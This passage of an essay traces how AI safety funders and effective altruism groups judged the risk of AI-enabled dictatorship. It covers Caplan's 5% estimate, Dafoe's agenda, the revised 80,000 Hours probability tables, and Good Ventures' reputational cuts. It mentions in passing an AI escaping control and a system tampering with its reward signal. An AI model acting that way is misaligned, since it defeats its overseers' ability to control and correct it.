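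Both dangers arise when people's work is no longer needed. *Extreme power concentration* argues that as capital replaces labour, people lose their leverage and control goes to the few who own most of the capital, even if many parties have advanced AI. Critch expects humans as a group to lose out to an automated economy, while the later post describes most humans losing out to its owners.

However, the remedies can conflict. Spreading advanced AI among many parties makes it harder for one of them to rule the rest, but it also gives more of them a reason to race and to hand decisions to machines. Putting a single careful project in charge reduces the racing but gives a would-be dictator an obvious target. Critch came closest to discussing the danger of dictatorship when he criticised the community for counting on alignment with a single stakeholder to save the world through "one big strong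 power-dynamic", but he did not ask what would happen if that stakeholder turned out to be a tyrant.

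## 2018–2024: what published estimates said about power concentration

Critch and Christiano argued from their impressions of a community, and neither estimated the probability that someone would use AI to rule everyone else. Later writers repeatedly cited a figure from the economist Bryan Caplan's chapter "The totalitarian threat" in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom co-edited. The same book included a chapter on AI risk by Yudkowsky.

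### Caplan's 5%

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. He repeated the figure on his Econlib blog in 2008 and admitted that it involved a lot of guesswork.

He argued, as 80,000 Hours later summarised it, that foreign armies defeated some totalitarian regimes and that others softened after a dictator died, as the Soviet Union did under Khrushchev, partly because people could see that freer countries were doing better. A totalitarian world government would have no foreign enemies and no freer neighbours.

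Caplan's odds therefore depended mostly on how many countries there would be:

| Assumption about the next thousand years | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| Only one country is left | 25% |
| Cheap genetic screening for personality, and parents choose freely | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |

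He worried most about people who wanted to unite the world against some other catastrophe, and asked them to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat". This was a criticism of the kind of people who write books about global catastrophic risks, and it may have made his subject less welcome among them. He wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over it himself.

### Misuse in Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI

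AI plays little part in Caplan's argument. Open Philanthropy's staff made the connection around 2015, when they first looked into AI as a cause. Their *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* covers both an AI that escapes control and governments that use AI as a weapon or a tool of social control. The staff thought such misuse was "potentially as important as the risks related to loss of control". They also noticed that people had analysed and debated it less, and that neither the Machine Intelligence Research Institute nor Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute had made it a major focus.

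One of their advisers was Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and later a co-founder of Anthropic. He suggested that governments could upset nuclear deterrence by using AI to plan and run military operations, and that this might be one of the most understudied and serious risks of advanced AI, and one of the hardest to address.

The field's largest funder initially judged that misuse might be as important as misalignment and was more neglected. Under effective altruism's formula of importance, neglectedness and tractability, misuse should then have ranked above misalignment unless it was much less tractable.

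In May 2016, Karnofsky announced that AI would be a major priority for Open Philanthropy. In his post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he sorted the dangers into three groups. The first was misuse, in which authoritarians, terrorists or other people seeking power would get hold of an enormously powerful technology. He thought the damage could be nearly limitless and perhaps permanent. The second was accidents, roughly what later writers call misalignment. The third was side effects of widespread automation, such as unemployment and inequality.

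He wanted more institutions to study how governments, companies and researchers should respond to powerful AI, and was particularly interested in ways to prevent its misuse. He suggested starting with surveillance and drones.

Karnofsky had a list of technical problems that researchers could start on at once to prevent accidents, such as stopping a system from tampering with its reward signal. He could say less about the strategy and policy work that might address misuse, where he had only a preliminary feeling that there was plenty to analyse. He had long worried that AI risk was intractable, and the technical problems were a large part of what changed his mind. A funder who thinks like this will put more money into preventing accidents even if he believes that misuse is just as bad.

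He did rate inequality and unemployment lower, partly because he considered them "somewhat less neglected than the other risks". He also expected them to develop gradually and to do less extreme damage. He gave no figure.

Power can also concentrate through the economy, so Karnofsky had put part of what people now call power concentration in the group he was least likely to work on. Crowding was one of his three reasons.

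### Dafoe's four catastrophes

The clearest early statement of the danger came from Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at the Future of Humanity Institute's Centre for the Governance of AI. Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, a research agenda, named four ways in which advanced AI could cause a catastrophe:

- robust totalitarianism
- war between great powers
- superhuman AI that does not share human values
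- competition that forces everyone to give up what they care about in order to keep up

Dafoe listed totalitarianism first. AI could give rulers reliable lie detectors, cheap surveillance of everyone, new ways to manipulate people, and autonomous weapons. He pointed out that dictators have always needed the consent of their officers and troops, and that these weapons would remove this check. Writers on AI-enabled coups were still making the same argument in 2026.

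Dafoe thought that technology could help citizens as well as tyrants. He suggested that AI advisers could help citizens take part in politics, and that software could help them act together. For example, a voter might promise to back a third party if 40% of the electorate made the same promise. He also thought encryption might let the police search data for evidence of crime without reading it.

Dafoe thanked Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Amodei for comments, conversations or related work, along with Carrick Flynn, who later ran for Congress in Oregon. This is hard to reconcile with the taboo explanation. If leading rationalists and effective altruists had thought the subject improper, it's hard to see how a document written partly for effective altruists, with their help, could have put dictatorship first in its list of catastrophes. Other academics close to the movement did not avoid the subject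 either. When Oxford's Global Priorities Institute took up AI as a new focus, it listed AI-enabled dictatorship among several possible catastrophes, including human extinction.

Dafoe named this danger but deliberately gave no advice about which questions mattered most, because he thought people should specialise according to their talents and interests. He called the possible effects of advanced AI "strikingly neglected", but he was referring to all of them, not to power concentration in particular.

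He did write that questions about domestic politics were generally less relevant if human-level AI came within ten years. This makes sense for public opinion and job losses, which take time to change a country, but not for a coup, because a president who suddenly gets an army that never disobeys does not need decades to seize power. An effective altruist who expected AI soon could still reasonably have taken the remark as a reason to leave the whole subject of dictatorship to others.

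Open Philanthropy's division of the field did not help, because it grouped power concentration with other risks. In the talk *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017), the officer in charge of its AI programme, distinguished misalignment from "strategic risks", which concern how influential actors will react to advanced AI. Those actors include would-be dictators and governments in an arms race, so somebody could work on strategic risks for years and study only the arms race.

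### "Much lower" than 5%

In June 2020, 80,000 Hours, the effective altruism movement's careers organisation, published a long list of issues outside its main priorities, based partly on suggestions from six of its advisers. It did not yet rate stable totalitarianism, but listed it among issues that might turn out to be as pressing as its top problems and that it had not investigated enough to judge. The same group included surveillance, liberal democracy and the danger of malevolent leaders. Many of the advisers guessed that 5–20% of the movement's resources should go to neglected issues like these, and 80,000 Hours thought the actual share was well below that.

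The entry on totalitarianism was a few sentences long. It described Caplan's worry and asked for more research.

The same list shows that the organisation was willing to name politics as a drawback. It put migration restrictions in a lower group and noted that the cause faced strong opposition "and so carries political risk", but it made no such remark about totalitarianism.

The first assessment was Hilton's *Risks of stable totalitarianism* (2022), a short profile for 80,000 Hours. Hilton reported Caplan's 5% estimate but judged the risk to be "much lower", because most long-lived totalitarian regimes would not last forever. He gave no number of his own.

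His reason does not address Caplan's estimate, which was for a regime lasting a thousand years or more, not necessarily forever. Hilton also quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) discusses dystopias as a kind of existential catastrophe. Ord argues that a regime can be an existential catastrophe without lasting forever, if humanity would be much more likely to collapse than to recover when it ended. A thousand-year tyranny that left humanity in that position would therefore qualify.

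80,000 Hours called the problem highly neglected and knew of nobody working on it full-time. It said it would be excited to see people work on the AI side, but was not sure what that work would look like. It rated the problem "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities.

### The 2024 calculation and its revision

In mid-2024 Stephen Clare replaced Hilton's short profile with a much longer one that included a calculation, from which readers at the time quoted three steps. Clare gave a 10% chance that somebody would invent an AI that gave its owner a decisive edge over rivals. He gave a 3% chance that a totalitarian state would get it first, or that the first state to get it would become totalitarian. He gave a 1% chance that this state could use the AI to stay in power forever. Their product is 0.003%, or about 1 in 30,000.

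Several readers thought this was too low. One asked why the chance of staying in power was only 1%, and why the regime had to be totalitarian when it got the AI, since it could start as a democracy or even a company. Another guessed that the chance of a totalitarian or fanatical regime permanently controlling a sizeable part of the future might be more than 1%. Clare put the chance at "much less than 1%" in 80,000 Hours' August 2024 newsletter, *Why Orwell would hate AI*.

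80,000 Hours then revised the page. When it posted the article to the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2024, 80,000 Hours said that it had already updated the text in response to feedback. The new estimate covered roughly the next century:

| Step | Original | Revised |
|---|---|---|
| The technology exists | 10% | 25% |
| Someone would use it to rule permanently | 3% | 25% |
| They succeed | 1% | 5% |
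| All three | 0.003% | 0.3% |

The exact product of the new figures is 0.3125%, or 1 in 320. 80,000 Hours rounded it to 0.3% and "about 1 in 330".

The estimate had risen about a hundredfold within a few months. The middle step changed the most because its definition had broadened. Originally, the owner of the AI had to be a totalitarian state or become one. The new version covered attempts to concentrate power by any leader or group, including an elected president or the head of a company.

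80,000 Hours mentioned Caplan's 5% next to its own figure, and a reader would naturally take Caplan to be far more worried. But his figure covers a thousand years. If the danger is the same in every century, a 5% chance over ten centuries is about 0.5% per century, since

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.005

The two estimates differ by less than a factor of two, though Caplan's covers only a world government and 80,000 Hours' also covers a state that dominates its rivals. Even so, the difference that Hilton had described with the words "much lower" had nearly disappeared.

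### How far the inputs can move

80,000 Hours was open about how uncertain its figures were and invited readers to try their own. Here is what happens if you do:

| Technology makes it possible | Someone tries | They succeed | Overall | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 5% | 0.31% | 1 in 320 |
| 10% | 25% | 5% | 0.13% | 1 in 800 |
| 25% | 90% | 1% | 0.23% | 1 in 440 |
| 25% | 90% | 5% | 1.1% | 1 in 89 |
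| 80% | 90% | 5% | 3.6% | 1 in 28 |
| 80% | 90% | 20% | 14.4% | 1 in 7 |

If a technology could keep a ruler in power forever, a 25% chance that someone would try to use it within a century looks much too low. The best evidence against this estimate is in the profile itself. About half the world's countries are autocracies, and several rulers have tried to postpone their own deaths. Kim Il-Sung received blood transfusions from young North Koreans, and Nursultan Nazarbayev's longevity research in Kazakhstan cost millions.

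The 5% chance of success is harder to judge, because nobody has ever had the technology. 80,000 Hours kept it low partly because it expected the rest of the world to resist. The estimate therefore assumes future effort by other people, and the organisation admitted that one reason to work on the problem would be to make sure the resistance happens. Karnofsky had reasoned the same way about accidents in 2016, judging them not very likely partly because he expected people to take precautions.

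The calculation also leaves out a scenario, because its last step requires a decisive advantage over rivals. A government could use AI to rule its own large country indefinitely without dominating any other, even if it bought, copied or stole the technology years after others had invented it. 80,000 Hours described this case and thought it might be the most likely way for totalitarianism to shape the long-term future. Fewer people would live under such a regime than under a world government, but leaving it out must make the total too low.

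Would a higher estimate have changed the ranking? Suppose that misalignment has a 10% chance of causing an equally bad outcome, that the two problems are equally tractable, and that 1,000 people work on misalignment, which is about what 80,000 Hours later estimated. The value of one more person is then proportional to the chance of catastrophe divided by the number of people already at work:

| Problem | Chance | People | Percentage points per person |
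|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | 10% | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Totalitarianism, original estimate | 0.003% | 10 | 0.0003 |
| Totalitarianism, revised estimate | 0.3% | 10 | 0.03 |
| Totalitarianism, revised estimate | 0.3% | 100 | 0.003 |
| Totalitarianism, with a 90% chance that someone tries | 1.1% | 100 | 0.011 |

At 1 in 30,000, totalitarianism is far behind misalignment even if only ten people work on it. At 0.3%, it is three times ahead with ten people working on it, but behind with a hundred. The formula exaggerates the value of joining a nearly empty field, because ten people cannot usefully absorb every newcomer, so the third row should not be taken literally. But it shows that 0.3% was not low enough to justify the ranking without a judgement that the problem was also hard to solve.

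80,000 Hours did make that judgement, observing that war, resistance movements and the deaths of dictators have ended totalitarian regimes in the past, and that most of its readers could not influence any of them. This is true of removing a dictator, but the same profile suggests ways to start on preventing one, such as legal or technical limits on autonomous weapons so that one person cannot command a large army of them. One reader replied that useful work in this area seemed no harder to find than in AI policy, which requires people to understand both politics and computer science.

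### Where crowding did count

80,000 Hours used crowding as an argument against a related cause, protecting liberal democracy. Its *Safeguarding liberal democracy* rates the cause "sometimes recommended", the same as stable totalitarianism, and explains that "a great deal of effort" already goes into it from political scientists, politicians, historians and others. 80,000 Hours added that it was not sure how to improve on this. The sentence was already in the June 2020 list.

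The page does not give the size of this effort. The closest figure is in the 2024 profile on totalitarianism, where 80,000 Hours guessed that think tanks and research institutes protecting democratic institutions spend $10 million to $100 million a year on this work. That is less than half of what Open Philanthropy thought private funders were spending on American prison reform in 2019, and Open Philanthropy had stayed in that field despite that spending.

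80,000 Hours also didn't dismiss the subject for being crowded, and named voting reform and election security as relatively neglected parts of it. It argued that AI makes democracy more important, since a government that answers to its people seems more likely to develop the technology in the public interest. It didn't ask how AI might be used against democracy, which would have been the neglected question within a crowded field, like the one Karnofsky had found in immigration.

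### Was "it is not neglected" a cover?

If people had used crowding as an excuse to avoid a political subject, there should be signs that they set it aside before estimating anything, kept their ranking when the estimate changed, and applied a looser standard to the problem they preferred.

Open Philanthropy judged misuse to be potentially as important as misalignment around 2015, but 80,000 Hours did not publish a probability of stable totalitarianism until 2024. By then the field had been working mainly on misalignment for two decades, so the 0.3% estimate cannot explain the priorities of 2010 or 2018, and nobody could have used it to justify them at the time. The reason people gave in writing before 2020 was Karnofsky's, that there was more to do about accidents straight away.

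The estimate had little effect on the ranking. 80,000 Hours rated the problem "sometimes recommended" in 2022, when it had no number, and gave it the same rating in October 2024, after its number had risen a hundredfold. The number was below 1% both before and after the increase, and a scale with only a few grades will not reflect every change. But because 80,000 Hours ranked problems by its formula, it should have considered whether one it called highly neglected, and now thought a hundred times more likely, belonged higher. It did move AI-enabled power grabs up its list in 2025.

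Misalignment was not tested in quite the same way, though the counting was fairer than one might expect. In 2015 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Future of Humanity Institute had budgets of about $1 million each, and Elon Musk had given $10 million for research grants. Open Philanthropy alone had given about $260 million by 2022, and it counted more than 240 grants in its AI programme by 2024. Under the formula, this growth should have greatly reduced the value of each newcomer, yet misalignment stayed near the top.

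Its supporters could answer that AI was improving quickly, so the danger seemed closer. That is a good answer, but it applies equally to the danger from dictators who would use the same AI. In 2016 Karnofsky gave at least a 10% chance that within twenty years AI would transform the world as much as the industrial revolution did. A steady 10% every twenty years is about 41% over a century. In 2024, after eight years of rapid progress, 80,000 Hours put the chance that technology would make permanent rule possible at 25%. The figures don't contradict each other, because AI could transform the economy without making a dictator immovable, but faster progress should have raised both.

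Low probability also counted less against work on catastrophic accidents than against work on stable totalitarianism. Karnofsky thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely but funded work on it anyway, because he was looking for unlikely events with enormous stakes. 80,000 Hours agreed that stable totalitarianism might be as bad as extinction or worse, but ranked it lower mainly because of its low probability. This falls short of a double standard, since these were different organisations eight years apart, and by 2024 many people in the field thought misalignment much more likely than Karnofsky had. Still, work on stable totalitarianism might have been treated more favourably if it had had more supporters.

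Karnofsky and 80,000 Hours used the same approach to decide who counted as working on AI risk and on totalitarianism. Karnofsky noted in 2016 that a large and growing field worked on AI, but he excluded most of it because it was not trying to reduce the risks. 80,000 Hours did the same for totalitarianism in 2024. It considered counting a share of NATO's military spending, which was almost $1.2 trillion in 2023. Even a thousandth of that would be $1.2 billion a year, enough to make the problem look crowded. But it concluded that hardly any of the institutions involved were thinking about a technological breakthrough that could bring back large-scale conquest and lock it in, so it kept the label "highly neglected".

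These writers said in print that a permanent dictatorship was unlikely and that they did not know how to prevent one. None of them set AI-enabled dictatorship aside on the grounds that too many people were already working on it. Karnofsky came closest, with his remark about inequality, and 80,000 Hours made the argument only about democracy in general. One reader of the 2024 profile called the area "arguably more crowded" than AI risk, but he was urging people to work on it. People may have made the argument in conversation.

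If political caution affected these judgements, it probably did so through the choice of examples. The 2024 profile opens with the Khmer Rouge and goes on to the Nazis, the Soviet Union and North Korea. It gives one sentence to a leader in a democracy who uses AI to undermine its institutions and disempower rivals. It recommends protecting democratic institutions, but warns that research on their decline is controversial because the subject is "highly politicised". Nobody in either American party would object to a warning about Pol Pot, but it will make readers think of invasions and uprisings, and reasonably conclude that researchers can do little.

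## 2022–2025: donors grow more careful about reputation

Researchers needed funding to study AI and dictatorship full-time, and most of the money for AI safety came from one couple, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. If they had decided that political subjects were too dangerous, the research could have stalled regardless of the probabilities 80,000 Hours published. They did become more careful, and they and their critics argued about it in public at unusual length. But their caution began to grow around 2023, when the field had already been overlooking power concentration for most of a decade.

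### How one donor's caution spreads

Good Ventures supplied more than half of the philanthropic money for AI safety in late 2024, according to Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had just helped another fund choose its grants. Even organisations that Good Ventures was happy to support often got 80% of their money from it.

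A large donor's refusal to fund a type of work may not matter if other donors can cover it. Suppose donors give $100 million a year, $75 million of it from one donor, and that donor refuses to support a type of work that deserves $10 million. The others can pay for all of it and leave more of everything else to the large donor, so no work loses funding. If the work deserves $40 million, the others can't cover it even if they spend their entire $25 million on it.

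Other donors did not fully replace Good Ventures' money. Todd guessed that organisations shut out by Good Ventures could reach only about a quarter of the available money. He had advised the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gives away money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. He estimated that in the fund's latest round, such organisations had to promise 1.5 to 3 times as much good per dollar as others to win a grant. The fund had planned to give $5 million to $15 million and gave more than $19 million, but it still could not fund every good applicant.

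Research on power concentration was a small enough field to avoid this problem. A dozen full-time researchers at $200,000 each would cost $2.4 million a year, which other donors could have provided.

A donor's caution can also stop people from applying for funding. For example, a researcher whose proposal would normally have a 40% chance of success might think there is a 50% chance that the donor has ruled the topic out. That lowers the expected chance to 20%, so the researcher writes a different proposal. The donor never receives the original one, so historians will find no record of a rejection.

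Habryka reported that people around Open Philanthropy had become afraid in this way. Moskovitz accepted that his decisions had caused "a chilling effect" but said he had not intended it. Good Ventures did not publish a list of the areas it was leaving, so grantees pieced one together in an online comment thread. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance and policy at Open Philanthropy, complained that most guesses he heard about why it had declined something were wrong. He may well have been right, but wrong guesses deter applicants as much as correct ones do.

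American law also bars charities from taking part in elections and limits the share of their budgets they may spend on lobbying. Groups can lobby more under another legal form, but then their donors get no tax deduction and foundations often can't support them. One former lobbyist for AI safety estimated that this makes about 38% of American giving unavailable to such groups. His best guess was that about 2.5% of spending on AI safety, or $20 million a year, went to direct advocacy. These rules would hamper a campaign for a law on who may command AI soldiers, but not research on the subject.

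### After FTX

When FTX, Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt in November 2022, effective altruism lost its second major source of funding and much of its good reputation.

Moskovitz had never thought two large donors were enough, but he had taken Bankman-Fried's arrival as a sign that more would come. Once the movement lost Bankman-Fried as a donor, Moskovitz wrote, the thought that "tomorrow, there will be more of us" no longer felt true. He became fixated on the movement's dependence on him, which he thought was bad for both its causes and himself.

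He also learned from the scandal that having a second donor would not protect him from blame. He wrote that outsiders now saw him as just another "adherent of SBF's worldview". Bankman-Fried's fund had given money away fast, and some effective altruists thought its weaker grants had made the whole movement look bad, including donors who had no part in those grants.

Journalists were meanwhile scrutinising effective altruists in Washington, where groups linked to the movement had begun to advise Congress on AI. A former employee of one group described the early coverage as brutal. Reporters presented the newcomers as naive, or as the corrupt pet project of billionaires with their own interests. The coverage later improved, which he first credited to the work of groups like his. A reader of his draft offered a better explanation, that reporters had realised AI companies had far more influence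 and had turned their attention to them.

Moskovitz gave an example from the criminal justice programme of donors being blamed for what a grantee did. He wrote that people in San Francisco widely reviled him and his wife for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney, though Moskovitz had not voted for Boudin. In 2019 the couple's foundation had given a group a grant for unrelated work, and the group later supported Boudin. A public statement correcting the story helped only a little.

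Moskovitz had once proposed giving money to an independent body so that he could truthfully say he did not control its choices. His team politely told him that critics would never accept this, and he came to agree. He concluded that the public holds donors responsible for every grant that results from their decisions.

### What Good Ventures gave up

In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of "sub-causes" that made up less than 5% of its yearly grants and less than 10% of any one focus area. It was not closing any whole programme and expected to keep increasing its giving, but it would no longer enter new causes by default. It said that working in so many areas had stretched its leaders too thin. It also said that the cuts did not reflect the value of the grantees' work, that it was very likely giving up significant opportunities, and that Open Philanthropy's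 staff had not made the decision.

Alexander Berger, who ran Open Philanthropy, apologised to the grantees. He gave research on whether AI systems might deserve moral concern as an example of work his staff had hoped to explore but Good Ventures would not fund. Grantees soon named other examples, such as the welfare of wild animals and shrimp, and organisations linked to the rationalist community, including Habryka's.

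Moskovitz then spent hours answering critics in the comments. Habryka guessed that the couple objected to work that could damage their reputation, or that was "weird" in ways that might harm them. Moskovitz at first called this basically right, but later took that back because readers kept focusing only on reputation. He said he was also short of energy, attention and political influence, which ran out sooner than money. The couple had cut the work where their convictions were weakest and the potential for pain was greatest.

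For example, he had little conviction that money for insects would do more good than money for chickens or pigs, so he no longer wanted to spend effort on that choice. He was also anxious about retribution for the couple's "national political work", which he called a stressful side hustle, but he continued it because he believed in it.

This second example is strong evidence against the idea that donors had adopted the movement's distaste for politics. In an election year, the movement's main donor was limiting how much trouble he took on, and he accepted a good part of it for national politics. By his own test, he would have turned down work on AI and dictatorship only if he found it both painful and unconvincing. A donor who feared retribution from a president might have found the subject painful, but he is unlikely to have found it unconvincing.

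His break with the rationalists, by contrast, was largely about politics. Rationalists try to judge an idea separately from its author's other beliefs, a habit they call decoupling. Moskovitz thought this had turned into a purity test that welcomed people with fringe opinions as long as they held one unpopular view that was true. He did not want to discover that he had paid for a platform for somebody he loathed. Habryka answered that rationalists were very selective about whom they respected, and that anyone who runs a forum has to host people they find despicable.

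LessWrong's norm against partisan politics had not protected the community from a political reputation, because Moskovitz was worried about whom rationalists invited and listened to rather than what they argued about on the site.

Some of the limits did not last. In October 2025 Berger's organisation reported that Good Ventures had become more open, though it did not consider this a huge change:

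| Work | Position after June 2024 | Position from October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Moral status of AI systems | Not funded | Open to recommendations |
| Right-of-centre AI policy | Some kinds not funded | Wider range, judged case by case |
| Research on the long-run future ("macrostrategy") | Limited | Wider range, judged case by case |
| Wild animals, rationalist organisations | Not funded | No change announced |

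The couple's dominance may not last either. Berger expects new AI fortunes to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy once Anthropic and OpenAI go public, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

### "Obviously" low in risk

In the interview that Aceso Under Glass' *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me* (2025) introduces, Habryka complained that grants had to be obviously low in reputational risk, which went further than the published cuts. Such a requirement could exclude projects that Moskovitz would have accepted. Suppose the staff like 100 projects, and Moskovitz would be comfortable with 80 of them if somebody explained them to him, but only 50 look safe at a glance. If the staff can ask him about each one, 80 get money; otherwise they send him only the 50, and the other 30 lose their grants although nobody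 objects to them. A lack of time for conversation would then have blocked more projects than his actual dislikes, which ruled out only 20.

Open Philanthropy declined to record its own episode and instead sent a written response, which the hosts read out at the end. Berger had already conceded part of the point in 2024, when he wrote that his organisation would set a higher bar for grants that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention. He said his staff would face somewhat more constraints and would probably disagree about how much of a drawback this was.

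Habryka's account fits what Berger and Moskovitz wrote, and he knew many of the people involved. But he was hardly neutral, since he had lost his own funding and thought Open Philanthropy's overall effect on the world was bad. His weakest claim is about motive, because Moskovitz repeatedly said that he felt responsible for what his money paid for, apart from what other people thought of him. A donor who doesn't want to pay for an event because he finds its speakers loathsome is following his conscience, even if he also avoids some bad press.

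### Money for the political right

The strongest version of the complaint was that Open Philanthropy would not fund any policy work even slightly right of centre. Todd's list of what Good Ventures had recently stopped funding included many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation.

In late 2024 Muehlhauser, of Open Philanthropy, confirmed that Good Ventures had told the organisation some time earlier that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might move, but thought it was far from true that they excluded everything "even slightly right of center". Good Ventures still funded plenty of work involving Republicans, he said, such as fellowships that place AI specialists in government, and almost everything it funded in American policy was nonpartisan or bipartisan.

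He also denied that the limit did much harm. Most people in AI policy were on the left, so he considered work that could reach conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and his team recommended such projects to other donors. He had millions of dollars available for them, perhaps tens of millions, but after years of searching he had found only a few that seemed good enough.

Habryka did not believe good projects were so rare. He thought Muehlhauser seldom met the people who could run them, partly because of choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He also estimated that Good Ventures supplied about 95% of the money Open Philanthropy influenced, so recommending projects to other donors could replace little of what Good Ventures withheld. Muehlhauser replied that the estimate was wrong, especially for his own team, and Habryka accepted that the figure might be much lower there.

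The limit was real, since Muehlhauser was the person best placed to know and had no reason to invent a limit that embarrassed his own organisation. Its size is uncertain because, if conservatives had heard that Good Ventures would not fund them, few would have applied, and Muehlhauser could not have distinguished this from a shortage of good projects.

The limit was also new, since Open Philanthropy had once paid the American Conservative Union Foundation to work on prison reform and the libertarian Niskanen Center to work on immigration. It was not neutral, because a neutral donor would have been equally wary of both sides. It made an already left-leaning field harder for conservatives to join, just as Republicans were winning the presidency and both houses of Congress. Anyone hoping to persuade the new government to accept limits on its own use of AI would have needed conservative allies.

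### The Center for AI Policy

The Center for AI Policy closed in 2025 because it ran out of money. It was a small Washington lobbying group that openly asked Congress for strong laws against catastrophic AI risks. It held more than 400 meetings with congressional staff in two years, persuaded three offices to strengthen draft bills, and endorsed two candidates for Congress, including the Republican Tom Kean Jr. Its most ambitious proposal would have required developers of advanced AI to get a licence, with outside auditors testing their systems.

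Donors who had eagerly given the centre six-figure sums in 2024 turned it down in 2025, and its director, Jason Green-Lowe, could not find out why. Open Philanthropy, Longview Philanthropy and several smaller funders all declined, mostly telling him only that other opportunities looked better.

Green-Lowe concluded that funders preferred research to advocacy for reasons they had not examined. By his count, three people were researching American AI governance for each person advocating a policy. He listed eleven ideas that academics had proposed, often years before, and that nobody had turned into a detailed bill. He then looked up the careers of the people who chose grants at the five main AI safety funders and sorted them by experience:

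| Background | People | Weight as political experts | Political experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definite experience of advocacy | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| Close call | 5 | 50% | 2.5 |
| Minor experience | 10 | 15% | 1.5 |
| Total | | | 5 |

Using similar weights, he counted the equivalent of 19 researchers, nearly four for every political expert. He thought people trained in research understood arguments for research more easily and tended to know the researchers who were applying.

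His count is rough. It relies mostly on public career profiles and leaves out the advisers whom funders consult informally. It also can't show whether funders came to believe in research before or after hiring researchers, and those who already believed in it would naturally hire them. But Open Philanthropy's history gives his argument a little support. When it entered criminal justice, it hired Cockburn, who knew the field, whereas on AI it hired a governance expert only in April 2025, shortly after finally turning down his centre.

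The former employee who described the press coverage believed, when he began his account of the closure, that funders opposed advocacy in general. After talking to people who knew the funders, he changed his mind and gave more weight to the centre's own faults. It had hired too quickly, put people in jobs that did not suit them, and lacked technical expertise. Its leaders disagreed about strategy, and two of the founding team left early. One was Thomas Larsen, a co-founder with many friends in AI safety, who had come to think that passing major laws would be harder than he had expected. Green-Lowe thought funders had read far too much into Larsen's departure.

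Open Philanthropy had also made large grants to another lobbying group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, so it was willing to fund some lobbying. A commenter on Green-Lowe's appeal gave a more ordinary explanation for the silence, saying that when every major funder passes on an organisation, there is usually a reason, which critics rarely want to state in public. Possible reasons included that the centre had offended people, had unrealistic proposals or was using up time that other groups needed. Green-Lowe answered that he would have accepted any of these if somebody had told him.

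Funders also worried that advocacy could do harm, whereas a useless research paper would only waste money. Congress seldom repeals a law outright, so a badly designed AI law could last for decades. A clumsy campaign could also tie the cause to one party, as happened with climate change. Green-Lowe himself estimated that an average congressional aide can spare 20 to 30 minutes a year for AI, and a bad first meeting could use up most of that.

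The former employee accepted that this justified a high bar, but he thought funders had set it too high. He argued that AI was becoming a political issue whether or not safety groups took part, so they had to weigh the risk of advocacy against the risk of leaving the subject to others. He also doubted that the groups were competing for a fixed amount of attention. Senator Richard Blumenthal spoke at one of the centre's events and later attended other groups' events on AI safety.

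A rule that favours research over lobbying should have helped the study of power concentration, which in 2024 mostly needed researchers. The centre's closure did little to set back that study, because its main bills concerned the safety of advanced AI in general. However, its proposed whistleblower protections would also have helped an engineer who discovered a plan to seize power by misusing a company's AI.

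### Did the caution reach power concentration?

Money was available for work on AI-driven power concentration. In 2024 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit separate from Open Philanthropy, offered up to $4 million for it. In *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, the institute said it wanted to find out who was already working on the problem as well as fund them. It chose 13 projects, an average of at most about $300,000 each.

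One project will review laws on mass surveillance and emergency powers to find where a government could abuse AI. Another will build an index of how far AI is helping rulers become more authoritarian, including in mature democracies. Others are less related to the danger of a coup, such as a system that lets publishers charge AI companies for using their articles. The institute also discouraged proposals that merely added to existing efforts against concentrated power. This was sensible in a crowded field, and no funder had done it for this subject before 2024.

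Forethought, the research group where Tom Davidson works, is the most informative case on the other side. In *2025 Fundraiser* (2025), Forethought asked for $3.9 million, partly to continue its work against AI-enabled coups. It already had enough to cover its basic budget until mid-December 2026. According to *Forethought has room for more funding*, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) had evaluated and endorsed the group and was pitching it to donors.

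When a funder endorses a group but looks for other people to pay for it, it may be working around its main donor's limits. Forethought does the kind of long-run research on which Good Ventures had only recently relaxed its position. It also studies how to regulate explosive economic growth, which Todd had listed among the subjects Good Ventures had dropped. But Coefficient Giving also had an innocent reason to seek other donors. In *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025*, Open Philanthropy called its decision to advise more donors a major change of direction, and it had long wanted AI safety groups to rely less on one couple.

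People who lost money from donors complained about cuts to funding for shrimp, digital minds, think tanks, high school programmes and LessWrong. None of the well-known complaints concerned a proposal on AI-enabled coups. This makes it unlikely that donors had a policy of refusing such work, but it is only weak evidence that they welcomed it, since a researcher who expected a refusal would not have applied.

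Muehlhauser also attributed the shortage of grants to his organisation's uncertainty about which AI risks, such as loss of control or concentration of power, were most worrying. It had therefore spent most of its money on training people and on basic research, and little on promoting particular remedies. That approach doesn't discriminate against power concentration, but it tends to reproduce the field's existing priorities because trainees learn from people already in the field.

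The timing is the strongest evidence against blaming donors' caution for the low priority given to AI-enabled coups and totalitarianism. Habryka says that caution began in mid-2023 at the earliest. By then, Open Philanthropy had put most of its effort into misalignment, and 80,000 Hours had rated stable totalitarianism below its top problems. Interest in AI-enabled coups grew in 2025, while most of Good Ventures' limits were still in force.

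## 2025: AI-enabled power grabs enter the priority lists

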